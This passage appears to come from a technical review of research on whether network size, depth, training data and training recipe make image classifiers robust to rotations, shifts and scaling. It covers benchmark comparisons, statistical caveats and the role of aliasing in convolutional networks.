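Part of the link with accuracy may also come from how LEE works. With two categories, a probability *p* changes at *p*(1 − *p*) times the rate at which the gap between the network's two scores changes. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. If accurate networks are more confident, they can have a much lower LEE even if their scores are no steadier. The 10-pixel test counts only changed predictions, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

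The errors were higher on test photographs than on training photographs, and higher still on unfamiliar material such as microscope images of tissue. The gap was about as large for transformers as for convolutional networks. A low error on ImageNet therefore may not mean a low error on other kinds of images.

### Six networks, layer by layer

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, examined the internal layers and outputs of four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, all pretrained on ImageNet. For each layer, they compared the response to a transformed picture with the transformed response to the original picture.

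Steadiness under shifts, measured at the networks' final layer, had an almost perfect rank correlation with clean accuracy. The correlation was weaker in the early and middle layers. For quarter-turn rotations, steadiness had little correlation with clean accuracy at any point before the pooling step, which averages each channel over the whole image.

With only six networks, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the weaker correlations prove little. The comparison between inner layers and outputs is more informative. ResNeXt-101 and Inception v3 had the highest rotation equivariance in their inner layers but the lowest at the output, while the vision transformer and two EfficientNets showed the reverse. A network's output can evidently be stable under rotation even when its inner layers are not.

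In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Bruintjes and colleagues trained 40-layer networks at one, two, four and eight times the standard width. The inner layers of the wider networks were less equivariant to shifts, but their outputs were about as invariant as those of the narrower ones. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that width helps little, though the experiment used small images and tested only shifts.

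### Agreement after a quarter turn

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, used much larger rotations. They turned each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which avoids interpolation, and compared the network's predictions before and after. Their measure, effective invariance, combines consistency with confidence:

$$
\mathrm{EI} =
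\begin{cases}
\sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t} & \text{if the top category stays the same} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *p̂* is the probability of the top category for the original picture, and *p̂*ₜ is the probability of the top category for the rotated picture. If a network classifies a picture as "teapot" with a probability of 0.9 before the rotation and 0.4 after it, the score is √0.36, or 0.6. If the top category changes to "jug", the score is zero whatever the two probabilities are. The network's rotation invariance is the average score over all pictures and all three angles. The calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled pictures.

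Deng and colleagues tested 150 classifiers from TIMM. Of these, 100 were trained only on the standard ImageNet set, 15 were also trained on large unlabelled collections, and 35 were pretrained on much larger datasets. Rotation invariance had a correlation of 0.929 with accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, after they converted accuracy to a scale that spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. The classifiers trained on extra images tended to have higher rotation invariance and higher accuracy.

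They repeated the analysis with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the network's output doesn't change, so it should correlate *negatively* with accuracy. The table gives both correlations for four sets of test pictures.

| Test pictures | Effective invariance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.929 | −0.861 |
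| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 0.928 | −0.173 |
| Sketches | 0.915 | 0.131 |
| Photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50 | 0.910 | −0.297 |

Accuracy and invariance are closely related on ordinary photographs by either measure, but on the harder pictures the relationship depends almost entirely on which measure is used. Deng and colleagues object to the divergence because a network that spreads its probability thinly over many categories looks invariant even when its answer changes. The objection is reasonable, but effective invariance has the opposite weakness of favoring confident networks. Suppose two networks both keep their answer after a rotation on 60% of pictures, one always with a probability of 0.9 and the other always with 0.6. Their effective invariance scores are 0.54 and 0.36, although their answers change equally often.

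These correlations involve only accuracy and invariance, so they cannot show whether parameter count matters. Quarter turns are also far outside the 20-degree range of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and the networks may rank differently at small angles.

### What parameter count adds to accuracy

Kirupakaran's September 2026 study of 20 classifiers does put size and accuracy into the same equation. It predicts characteristic scale, the smallest relative picture size at which a network keeps a set share of its clean accuracy:

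$$
S_c = 1.619 - 1.246\,A - 0.006 \log P
$$

*A* is clean accuracy as a fraction and *P* is the parameter count. An extra ten percentage points of accuracy lowers the predicted characteristic scale by about 0.12, so the network tolerates smaller pictures. A tenfold increase in parameters at the same accuracy lowers it by at most 0.014.

Parameter count hardly improves on a prediction from clean accuracy alone, and its coefficient is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.80).

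This doesn't rule out a moderate separate effect of size in either direction. A *p*-value of 0.80 with 20 models corresponds to a partial correlation of about −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.50 to 0.40. The largest network has 88.6 million parameters, so the study provides no evidence about models as big as ViT-L/16 or the large BEiT. Because the equation leaves out depth, the study also can't test whether depth helps more than width.

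Kirupakaran also tested whether architectural family helps explain characteristic scale once accuracy is taken into account. Adding family to accuracy raised the explained share of the variation from 79.2% to 85.9%, which was not significant (*p* = 0.55). But the test had little chance of finding a real difference, because it involved estimating six additional coefficients from 20 networks, and two of the seven families, ViT and Swin, had only one member each.

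Kirupakaran, the sole author, omits several details needed to repeat the work, including what share of its accuracy a network had to keep, and offers the code only on request. That threshold can change the ranking. In Maheshwari's shrinking test, ResNet-50 kept 89% of its clean accuracy at a scale of 0.6 and ViT-B/16 kept 87%, so a threshold of 88% would make ResNet-50 the more tolerant network. At a scale of 0.3 they kept 33% and 36%, so a threshold of 35% would favour ViT-B/16.

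The paper also doesn't explain how the software resized the pictures or whether it filtered them to prevent aliasing. The software may have fed the small pictures directly to the networks that accept them, or enlarged them all again first.

The paper's confusion about whether a larger characteristic scale means more or less tolerance also affects its prediction that networks with steadier internal features will have larger characteristic scales. It found no association between feature steadiness and characteristic scale (a correlation of −0.003). The confusion reverses the conclusions about individual networks but doesn't change the regressions. By the paper's own definition, Swin-T's deviation of 0.057 means that it tolerates shrinking about as well as a typical network with 4.4 points lower clean accuracy.

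*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) also reports no correlation between parameter count and robustness, although one of its figure captions suggests that size does play a role. The paper covers noise, blur and adversarial changes to pixels, so it is only indirect evidence about geometric robustness.

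### Accuracy as an intermediate step or a side effect

Kirupakaran's regressions are consistent with two quite different explanations. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.66 between clean accuracy and the logarithm of parameter count. The correlation between size and tolerance of shrinking is 0.61, of which about 0.57 comes from larger networks being more accurate and only 0.04 remains.

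One explanation is that extra parameters make a network more accurate, which in turn makes it more robust. If so, the whole 0.61 reflects a real benefit of size, and adjusting for accuracy hides most of that benefit.

The other explanation is that the larger networks in the sample were trained better, which raised both their accuracy and their robustness. The extra parameters might then do nothing for robustness, and someone who doesn't adjust for accuracy would mistake the effect of better training for a benefit of size.

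Training can have effects this large. *CNS-Bench* compares two base-size vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, an ordinary ViT and DeiT-3, which has a more modern training recipe. It measures error as a network's loss of accuracy divided by AlexNet's, so lower is better. The ordinary ViT scores 0.926 and DeiT-3 scores 0.610. Within the DeiT-3 family, going from the small model to the huge one lowers the error only from 0.747 to 0.582. These figures are for changes such as snow, fog and cartoon style, so the relative effects of training and size may differ for rotations. *CNS-Bench* attributes part of the improvement with size to higher clean accuracy, which again fits both explanations.

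If training affects both accuracy and robustness, adjusting for accuracy can even make a helpful increase in size look harmful. Suppose that accuracy *A* is the sum of size *S* and training quality *Q*, and that training quality also helps robustness *R* directly:

$$
A = S + Q, \qquad R = A + Q
$$

With training held fixed, one extra unit of size raises accuracy by one unit and robustness by one unit. But *Q* equals *A* − *S*, so the second equation can also be written as

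$$
R = 2A - S
$$

Among equally accurate networks, each extra unit of size now seems to lower robustness by one unit, because a larger network that is no more accurate than a smaller one must have had worse training. A similar effect might contribute to the negative partial correlation in Wang and colleagues' table, although differences between architectures could also produce it.

Leaving accuracy out doesn't solve the problem if larger networks usually get better training. Since *R* is also *S* + 2*Q*, if training quality rises by half a unit on average for each unit of size, then each unit of size will appear to add two units to *R* instead of one. To find the true effect, a researcher would have to hold training fixed and vary size.

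Adjusting for accuracy is useful to someone choosing between pretrained classifiers, who usually knows their clean accuracy already and wants to know whether parameter count helps predict robustness any further. For shrunken images, Kirupakaran's results suggest that it adds very little. A developer can't use these regressions to determine whether training a larger network would improve robustness.

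### Related models are not independent data points

The usual formulas for confidence intervals and *p*-values assume that each model provides independent evidence. But ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design and often a training recipe. If a shared recipe makes models unusually robust, both will lie above the trend for the same reason.

Classifiers also make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, two networks that are each right on 75% of pictures would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of them. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites earlier work which found that this share is about 25 percentage points higher for ImageNet models than independence predicts. For every pair among its own 66 models, the less accurate network was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of pictures.

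*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that models' errors overlap most within an architectural family, but the overlap between families is also very high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that language models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, or are similar in size.

Shared errors make a comparison between two networks more precise, but a trend across many networks becomes less certain when related networks deviate from it together. A common approximation for the number of independent models that a sample is worth is

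$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}
$$

where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between deviations within a group. If the 410 classifiers formed groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 75 independent models. This is a pessimistic case, since it assumes that size or accuracy varies mainly between groups. Seventy-five models are still enough to establish a strong correlation, but a similar reduction would matter more for samples of 18 or 20.

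Kirupakaran estimated a 95% confidence interval of −0.961 to −0.776 for the correlation between characteristic scale and accuracy by repeatedly resampling individual networks. That method treats five ResNets as independent, so the interval is probably too narrow. Kirupakaran also ran a better check, recomputing the correlation with one whole family left out at a time. It stayed between −0.915 and −0.845, so no single family is responsible for it. But networks in different families can still be related, because one team may train a ResNet and an EfficientNet with the same recipe.

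## Comparisons that vary size, training data and training method separately

Large pretrained classifiers have often also been trained better, so surveys of them can't separate the effect of size on robustness from the effect of training. A few studies varied one factor at a time, or two in combination, and kept the rest as constant as possible.

### More parameters within one family

Gruver and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families from their survey of 410 classifiers, XCiT (a variant of the vision transformer) and EfficientNet (a convolutional family). In both families, the larger models had a lower local equivariance error under shifts, meaning that their output changes more slowly as the image begins to shift.

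This comparison holds the general design fixed, but a larger EfficientNet has more layers, wider layers and a higher input resolution than a smaller one, so its lower error could come from any of these. The test also covers only tiny shifts, not rotation or scaling.

Gruver and colleagues similarly varied the training data while keeping the same network, a large ResMLP (a relative of the Mixer, without convolution or attention). The version trained on more images had a lower error, so more data can make a network steadier under small shifts without adding parameters.

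### Size crossed with the amount of data

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues varied both factors in one experiment. Their small network was a ResNet-50. Their large one, ResNet-101x3, has 101 layers, about twice as many, and each is three times as wide, so it has about 2 × 3² = 18 times as many parameters.

They pretrained both networks on subsets of ImageNet-21k with 1.3, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million pictures, using five lengths of training for each subset. They then repeated this with subsets of JFT. Finally, they fine-tuned every network in the same way on the standard ImageNet categories, so even the networks with the least pretraining data saw the standard photographs.

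Djolonga and colleagues measured sensitivity to rotation and object size with SI-Score, the set of objects pasted onto plain backgrounds. The table gives each network's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy in its best setting. The rotation columns show averages over the 17 tilted angles, calculated for this report from the published values for each angle. The small-object columns are for objects that cover 10% of the picture.

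| Pretraining pictures | Rotated, ResNet-50 | Rotated, ResNet-101x3 | Small, ResNet-50 | Small, ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million, ImageNet-21k | 61.8 | 60.1 | 39.7 | 47.3 |
| 13 million, ImageNet-21k | 63.3 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 59.5 |
| 1.3 million, JFT | 58.5 | 60.5 | 36.9 | 48.6 |
| 13 million, JFT | 60.4 | 68.1 | 50.4 | 65.4 |

Network size and training data seem to improve resistance to rotation only in combination. When trained on 1.3 million images, the large network is 1.7 points behind the small one with ImageNet-21k and 2.0 points ahead with JFT. With 13 million images, it leads by 5.9 and 7.7 points, respectively. Ten times as much data adds less than two points to the small network's score but eight or nine to the large one's.

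The differences at 1.3 million pictures are too small to mean much. As the ImageNet-21k subset grows, the ResNet-50 average goes from 61.8 to 62.7, 61.4, 63.4 and 63.3, rising or falling by up to two points at a time without any clear cause. Djolonga and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, which would show how much of this is chance. The large network's gains are much bigger than these changes, and they appear with both collections.

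The pattern differs for small objects, where the large network leads by 8 to 12 points even with the least data, and more data helps both networks. For objects that fill half the picture, the large network's lead shrinks to 0.1 points with ImageNet-21k. ResNet-50 rises from 79.1 to 85.4 as the data grow, while ResNet-101x3 falls from 87.9 to 85.5.

Djolonga and colleagues report that more training data improved accuracy more for objects near the edges of the image than for objects in the middle, which made networks less sensitive to an object's position. This effect was stronger in the larger network.

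These results may help explain why, in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ResNets did no better under attack with 152 layers than with 50, while the large ViT and the large BEiT beat their base versions by 8 to 9 points. This pattern roughly fits Djolonga and colleagues' rotation results if the transformers had much more training data, as seems likely for the ViTs. Maheshwari's ResNets are a counterexample, since ResNet-152 kept more of its accuracy under rotation than ResNet-50 did, apparently with the standard training set alone.

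### Unusual poses and moving cameras

Djolonga and colleagues found a similar interaction using real pictures instead of artificial images with pasted objects. One of their tests, ObjectNet, contains photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. A second test uses video and counts a frame as correct only if the network also classifies the ten frames before it and the ten after it correctly. This is roughly a worst-case test over the natural movements of a camera and its subject.

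The table shows how much the error rate fell when ResNet-101x3 replaced ResNet-50, with pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction would lower an error rate from 50% to 45%.

| Pretraining pictures | ObjectNet, short training | ObjectNet, long training | Video, short training | Video, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 5.0% | −0.5% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
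| 5.2 million | 9.7% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| 13 million | 12.6% | 16.4% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

Short training lasted about 112,000 steps, and long training lasted ten times as many. On the smallest set, long training went through each picture about 900 times, and the large network lost all its advantage on ObjectNet. Djolonga and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a network memorises its training pictures instead of learning something more general.

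But a larger network sometimes helped even when data was scarce. With 1.3 million images from JFT, the larger network cut the ObjectNet error by 8% to 10%, depending on the length of training. So the kind of images seems to matter as well as the number.

ObjectNet and the videos also mix changes in pose and position with clutter, lighting and motion blur. Results on them show that larger models trained on more data do better in realistic conditions, but not how much of the improvement comes from handling geometric changes better.

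The paper's abstract describes model size as a separate influence on robustness, and the experiment supports that for large training sets. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of extra layers from that of extra width, because ResNet-101x3 has both.

### ResNets and transformers with three amounts of data

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared five ResNets with several vision transformers. They pretrained three versions of each model, one on 1.3 million standard ImageNet pictures, one on 12.8 million from ImageNet-21k and one on 300 million from JFT, then fine-tuned them all to the standard ImageNet categories.

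For their geometric test, they used Engstrom and colleagues' grid search. They combined 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees either way with nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts of up to 16 pixels, for 2,511 versions of each of 1,000 pictures.

All the networks were vulnerable. The transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of comparable size, but those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had expected that large patches might make a transformer sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch.

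Wang and colleagues' table shows the same advantage for smaller patches, so two different searches found it. Parameter count and depth don't capture this design choice, because changing the patch size barely changes either.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues show accuracy under the grid search in a bar chart and draw no conclusion there about model size. Their statements that robustness improves with size come from other tests, which used corrupted images, artistic renditions, images chosen to fool a ResNet-50, and small adversarial changes to pixels. Citing the paper as evidence that large transformers resist rotation therefore goes beyond what it reports.

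The corruption test is still useful for showing how size, depth and data can interact. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the pictures. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Standard ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 46.1 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 51.1 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
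| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 53.4 | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 52.2 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 49.3 | 70.0 | 76.1 |

The larger transformer does 2.9 points worse than the smaller one with the standard training set, but 8.4 points better with JFT. Larger ResNets do better than smaller ones at every amount of training data, and their advantage also grows with more images.

The first four rows also combine two depths with two widths, which is rare. Doubling the depth of the narrow ResNet adds 4.1, 5.1 and 7.8 points for the three training sets. Tripling its width adds 5.0, 6.9 and 12.9 points, but multiplies the parameter count by nine, which is a little over three doublings. Depth therefore adds two to three times as much as width per doubling of the parameter count.

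This calculation may favour depth, because the first doubling usually brings the largest gain. But making the *wide* ResNet deeper also adds 2.3, 3.2 and 5.0 points for less than one doubling, still more than the average for width. For noise and blur, this supports Wang and colleagues' claim that depth is the better use of parameters. The claim may not hold for rotations, shifts and scaling, since robustness to one kind of change often fails to predict robustness to another.

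### The same network with a new training recipe

Gruver and colleagues compared training methods using three versions of ResNeXt-50, a network almost identical to ResNet-50. One was the standard version, one was trained with the recipe from *ResNet strikes back*, and one was trained on a much larger set of images, most of them unlabeled. The last two had lower equivariance error under shifts than the standard version, although all three had the same architecture and number of parameters.

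The point of comparison was Blur-Pool, an anti-aliasing layer designed to make a convolutional network's output change less when the image shifts. Many networks shrink their internal maps by keeping only every second value, so moving the image by one pixel can change which values survive. Blur-Pool averages neighbouring values first, which removes detail the smaller map can't represent.

Adding Blur-Pool, a layer built to reduce the error, lowered it in a ResNet-50. Gruver and colleagues say in their main text that ordinary improvements in training lowered it about as much, but in a figure caption they say that training recipe and scale can lower it more.

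That is surprising because the newer recipe doesn't specifically train a network to ignore shifts. It relies heavily on Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another. Both also change how confident a network's predictions are, which may account for some of the lower error.

For larger movements, the best evidence about training is still Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, whose worst-case accuracy rose by about 21 points when only the training changed. No comparison of model sizes in this section shows a measured worst-case gain that large.

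Gruver and colleagues also tested how far training can substitute for a specialised design when rotation matters a lot. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, on handwritten digits rotated to every possible angle. Its error rate was 1.14%. Six networks designed to handle rotation had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%, and the transformer beat four of them. The result shows that a general-purpose network can learn to handle rotation from examples, although digits are far easier to classify than photographs.

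### What networks learn from ordinary photographs

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the effects of architecture, training images and augmentation. They compared ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, before and after training, and with and without the usual augmentation.

They worked with the embedding, the list of numbers that a network produces just before it chooses a category. Their measure of invariance is

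$$
\mathrm{Inv} = \frac{b - d}{b}
$$

where *d* is the distance between the embeddings of a picture and its transformed copy, and *b* is the typical distance for two unrelated pictures. If unrelated pictures are 0.8 apart and a shift moves the embedding by 0.2, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the transformation has no effect.

The results differed by transformation:

- **Shifts:** training made both networks more invariant. The usual augmentation helped a little further.
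- **Magnification:** training left the average invariance about the same but made it vary less between pictures. Augmentation added almost nothing.
- **Rotation and shear:** training made the networks *less* invariant than they had been with random weights.

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the training photographs. They also found that training tends to strengthen invariance to the ways pictures within a category actually differ, and to weaken invariance to other changes. Most photographs are taken the right way up, so training does little to make a network ignore orientation, and orientation may even help it tell categories apart.

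This would explain why a larger network trained on the standard photographs might not resist rotation any better, since its extra capacity would be of little use with so few tilted objects to learn from. A larger collection presumably contains more objects at odd angles, which fits Djolonga and colleagues' finding that network size helped with rotation only when there were plenty of pictures. This explanation is a guess, because neither study counted the tilted objects.

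Architecture mattered less than one might expect. The transformer was more invariant to shifts than the ResNet before training, and slightly more invariant afterwards. The untrained ResNet was equivariant to shifts, as its sliding filters would suggest, but this didn't make its final embedding invariant.

The study has only one network of each type. An embedding can also move without changing the predicted class, so a lower invariance score for rotation does not necessarily mean lower accuracy on rotated pictures.

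Bouchacourt and colleagues also separately tested the components of the standard augmentation, which crops a random part of each training picture and enlarges it. The crop can cover as little as 8% of the picture, so an object's area can grow up to 12.5 times. The table shows the effect of each component on ResNet-18's clean accuracy.

| Training augmentation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
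| Crops of random size, always central | 67.8% |
| Crops of fixed size, random position | 67.9% |
| Shifts of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Standard crops, random size and position | 70.1% |

Augmenting with shifts alone brings most of the benefit, even though convolutional networks are supposed to handle shifts well. The results in the table span 6.6 points, with the number of layers and parameters unchanged. Because clean accuracy predicts robustness so well across models, a difference in augmentation could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

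Accuracy also depends on how often each crop size appears in training. When Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the same range but made very small crops much more common, objects looked much larger in training than in the test, and accuracy fell to 63.7%. Djolonga and colleagues found a related mismatch at test time, and could often raise accuracy on ObjectNet substantially by changing the input resolution. A comparison of model sizes that lets resolution vary may therefore partly measure the effect of how large objects appear.

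### Why an old ResNet is a poor match for a new transformer

Many papers compare transformers with ResNets to test whether attention or convolution is more robust. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, argue that these comparisons often put the ResNets at a disadvantage. The transformers usually have newer training recipes and higher clean accuracy. They also contain newer components unrelated to attention, such as a different form of normalisation.

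Whether a vision transformer does better than a convolutional network can depend on which convolutional network it is compared with. In Keremis and colleagues' rotation tests, ViT-B/16 did better than ResNet-50 but worse than ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network of similar size to ViT-B/16.

Vishniakov and colleagues therefore paired two more closely matched models, ConvNeXt-Base with 89 million parameters and a DeiT-3 transformer with 87 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, need similar amounts of computation and reach 85.5% accuracy on clean images. A second pair, trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.3% and 67.0% without fine-tuning.

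One of their tests uses ImageNet-X, in which people have marked how each photograph differs from a typical one, for example in the object's pose or size. A model's score for each kind of difference is an error ratio:

$$
\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on the marked photographs}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}
$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model makes mistakes twice as often as usual on those photographs. Smaller objects were among the hardest cases for all four models. The two fine-tuned models had similar ratios for nearly everything, including pose and smaller objects, and differed clearly only for unusual styles and objects partly hidden by a person. So when size, accuracy and pretraining data are similar, the choice between convolution and attention makes little difference on these photographs.

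The CLIP models' lower error ratios may not mean that their training makes them more robust, because the maximum possible ratio is lower for less accurate models. It is about 3 for a model that is wrong on 33% of all pictures and almost 7 for one that is wrong on 14.5%.

On a set of computer-generated images, ConvNeXt did better than the transformer on almost every factor in both pairs, so the matched models still differed. Their training wasn't fully matched either, because Vishniakov and colleagues used pretrained weights and couldn't control the number or quality of the images each model was trained on.

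### Fewer parameters and steadier answers

Removing parameters can also make a network more robust. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) changed the last stage of VGG-16. This stage normally has a separate weight for every position in the internal maps, so a feature that moves is multiplied by different weights. They added global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average and so discards the feature's position.

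The experiment used 160 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. It shifted the images by up to 50 pixels and filled the gap at the edge with repeated copies of the image. The average relative loss across the shifts was 0.09 for the original design and 0.05 for the modified designs.

The paper advertises a 98% reduction in trainable parameters, from 5.24 million to 82,080. This counts only the last stage, because the convolutional layers kept their pretrained weights. The whole network shrank from 19.96 to 14.80 million parameters, or by 26%. (The 90% reduction that the paper also mentions is relative to the original VGG-16, with about 138 million.)

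The convolutional weights were kept fixed, so the smallest version and the original have the same 14.7 million of them, and differences in how those layers were trained can't explain the result. The location of parameters in a network can therefore matter more than their number.

Accuracy still rises and falls with the exact size of the shift, because earlier layers pool their maps in fixed windows. If the windows are two pixels wide, a two-pixel shift lines up with them again, but a one-pixel shift doesn't. There is also little reason to expect averaging over positions to help with rotation or scaling, since it discards an edge's position but not its angle or size. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues use rotation and scaling only as controls, to check whether the change is specific to shifts.

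ResNets already end with global average pooling, so they can't gain from adding it. The change is more relevant to comparisons that include VGGs, whose very large final layers increase their parameter counts without making their predictions more stable.

### An experiment that would isolate depth

None of these comparisons tests whether depth improves geometric robustness at a fixed parameter count. Djolonga and colleagues' large network is both deeper and wider than their small one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues vary depth and width separately across four ResNets, but the wide ones have several times as many parameters.

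A decisive experiment would trade one for the other. A deeper network has to be narrower to keep the same number of parameters. Starting from the standard ResNets, the widths would be approximately:

| Layers | Width for 26 million parameters | Width for 102 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 101 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 152 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

A width of 1 means the standard ResNet width. The exact values would need small adjustments because the final layer grows only in proportion to the width.

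All six networks would need the same training images, augmentation, loss, training length and input resolution. The best learning rate may differ between a narrow, deep network and a wide, shallow one, so each design should get the same number of trial runs to find it. The experimenters should also repeat the comparison with about 1.3 million and 13 million images, since the effect of network size on resistance to rotation seems to depend on the amount of training data.

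Each design would need several training runs from different random starting weights. Suppose that worst-case accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs per design, the difference between two designs would have a standard error of

$$
1.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.95
$$

points, so a real gap of about three points would usually show up. Six designs, two amounts of data and five runs make 60 networks. At GeoRobust's speed on a ResNet-50, testing each of them on the same 5,000 pictures would take about 16 days on one graphics card, and somewhat longer for the larger networks. Training them would cost far more.

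The experimenters should report robustness to rotation, shift and scaling separately as well as together, along with clean accuracy. They shouldn't adjust the main result for clean accuracy, because depth may improve robustness by making a network more accurate.

If Wang and colleagues are right about depth, worst-case accuracy should rise from 50 to 152 layers within each column of the table. If only the parameter count matters, accuracy should stay level within each column and be higher in the second column. If their result came mainly from training, the differences between depths and between columns should both be small compared with the gain from more data or a better training method.

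## Why depth and size may or may not produce invariance

No published experiment isolates the effect of depth, but the mathematics of convolution shows what extra layers could and couldn't do. This is clearest for shifts, which would not change a convolutional network's output at all if the network never downsampled its feature maps.

### Shifts without subsampling

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so it is equivariant to shifts, meaning that when an object moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. The ReLU, a common step between layers that replaces negative values with zero, acts on each position separately, so it preserves this property. A ResNet ends with global average pooling. Moving numbers around doesn't change their average, so the classifier would receive the same input wherever the object was.

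Azulay and Weiss point out that such a network would be invariant to shifts at any depth, even for pictures unlike those in its training set, as long as nothing enters or leaves the frame. They built a small one for CIFAR-10 that reached about 80% accuracy, similar to an ordinary version. Shifts didn't change its predictions, even when the pictures were shrunk to sizes absent from its training set.

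Running every layer at full resolution takes too much computation for larger pictures, so ImageNet networks subsample. A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second position in each direction. A standard ResNet does this five times, so neighbouring positions in its last maps are 2⁵ = 32 pixels apart in the picture. Exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels along both axes, or one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts. For Inception-ResNet-v2, a deeper convolutional network, Azulay and Weiss put the spacing at 60 pixels and the share of shifts with exact invariance at one in 3,600.

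Alabau-Bosque and colleagues confirmed this pattern on handwritten digits, using pooling windows of two, three and four pixels.

### The sampling condition

Subsampling is harmless if the positions that remain determine the ones that were dropped. By the sampling theorem, this holds when the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the map. For a stride of two, the map must contain no wave that repeats in fewer than four positions. Interpolation can then recover every response:

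$$
r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)
$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the response at position *x*, the *x*ᵢ are the positions kept, and *B* is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

$$
\sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i)
$$

where *K* is a constant. The sum over the remaining positions is therefore proportional to the full sum, which a shift doesn't change, and global pooling still gives invariance.

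Subsampling causes aliasing if the feature map contains finer detail than the smaller grid can represent. For example, after a stride of two, a wave that repeats three times in eight positions looks like one that repeats once. When the real wave moves one position to the right, the apparent wave moves three positions to the left. Gruver and colleagues prove that aliasing alone causes this kind of error in a network's response to shifts.

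### Seven numbers and a ReLU

The usual remedy is to blur a feature map before subsampling it. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why this isn't enough. The input is a row of seven numbers containing a single 1, and a second version moves the 1 by one place. The blurring filter has weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

| Step | First version | Sum | Shifted version | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
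| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second number | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with a threshold of 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Without the blur, subsampling would keep the 1 in the shifted version and lose it in the first, giving sums of 0 and 1. Blurring makes the sums equal because alternate weights of the filter have the same total: 1 + 6 + 1 = 4 + 4. But the ReLU then removes both 4s and keeps the 6, and the sums differ again. (A standard ReLU would subtract 5 before cutting off negative values, which gives 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 6. The sums still disagree.)

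A better blurring filter doesn't solve the problem. Even with a theoretically perfect one, the largest value after subsampling is 1 in one version and about 0.64 in the other, so a ReLU with a threshold between them keeps the first value and sets the second to zero. The ReLU's sharp cut-off also adds high frequencies that the coarser grid can't represent. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks that blur before subsampling, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer for about 15% of small photographs placed on a larger background.

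A network might learn to avoid aliasing during training, but its design limits this. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos et al., 2021) traces the problem in ResNets to the shortcut connections that subsample. Their filters cover a single position, so they can't average neighbouring values before a stride of two discards three of every four positions. Earlier layers could compensate by producing smoother maps, but neither more data augmentation nor more layers elsewhere can make a one-position filter blur its input.

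### Deeper layers and deeper networks

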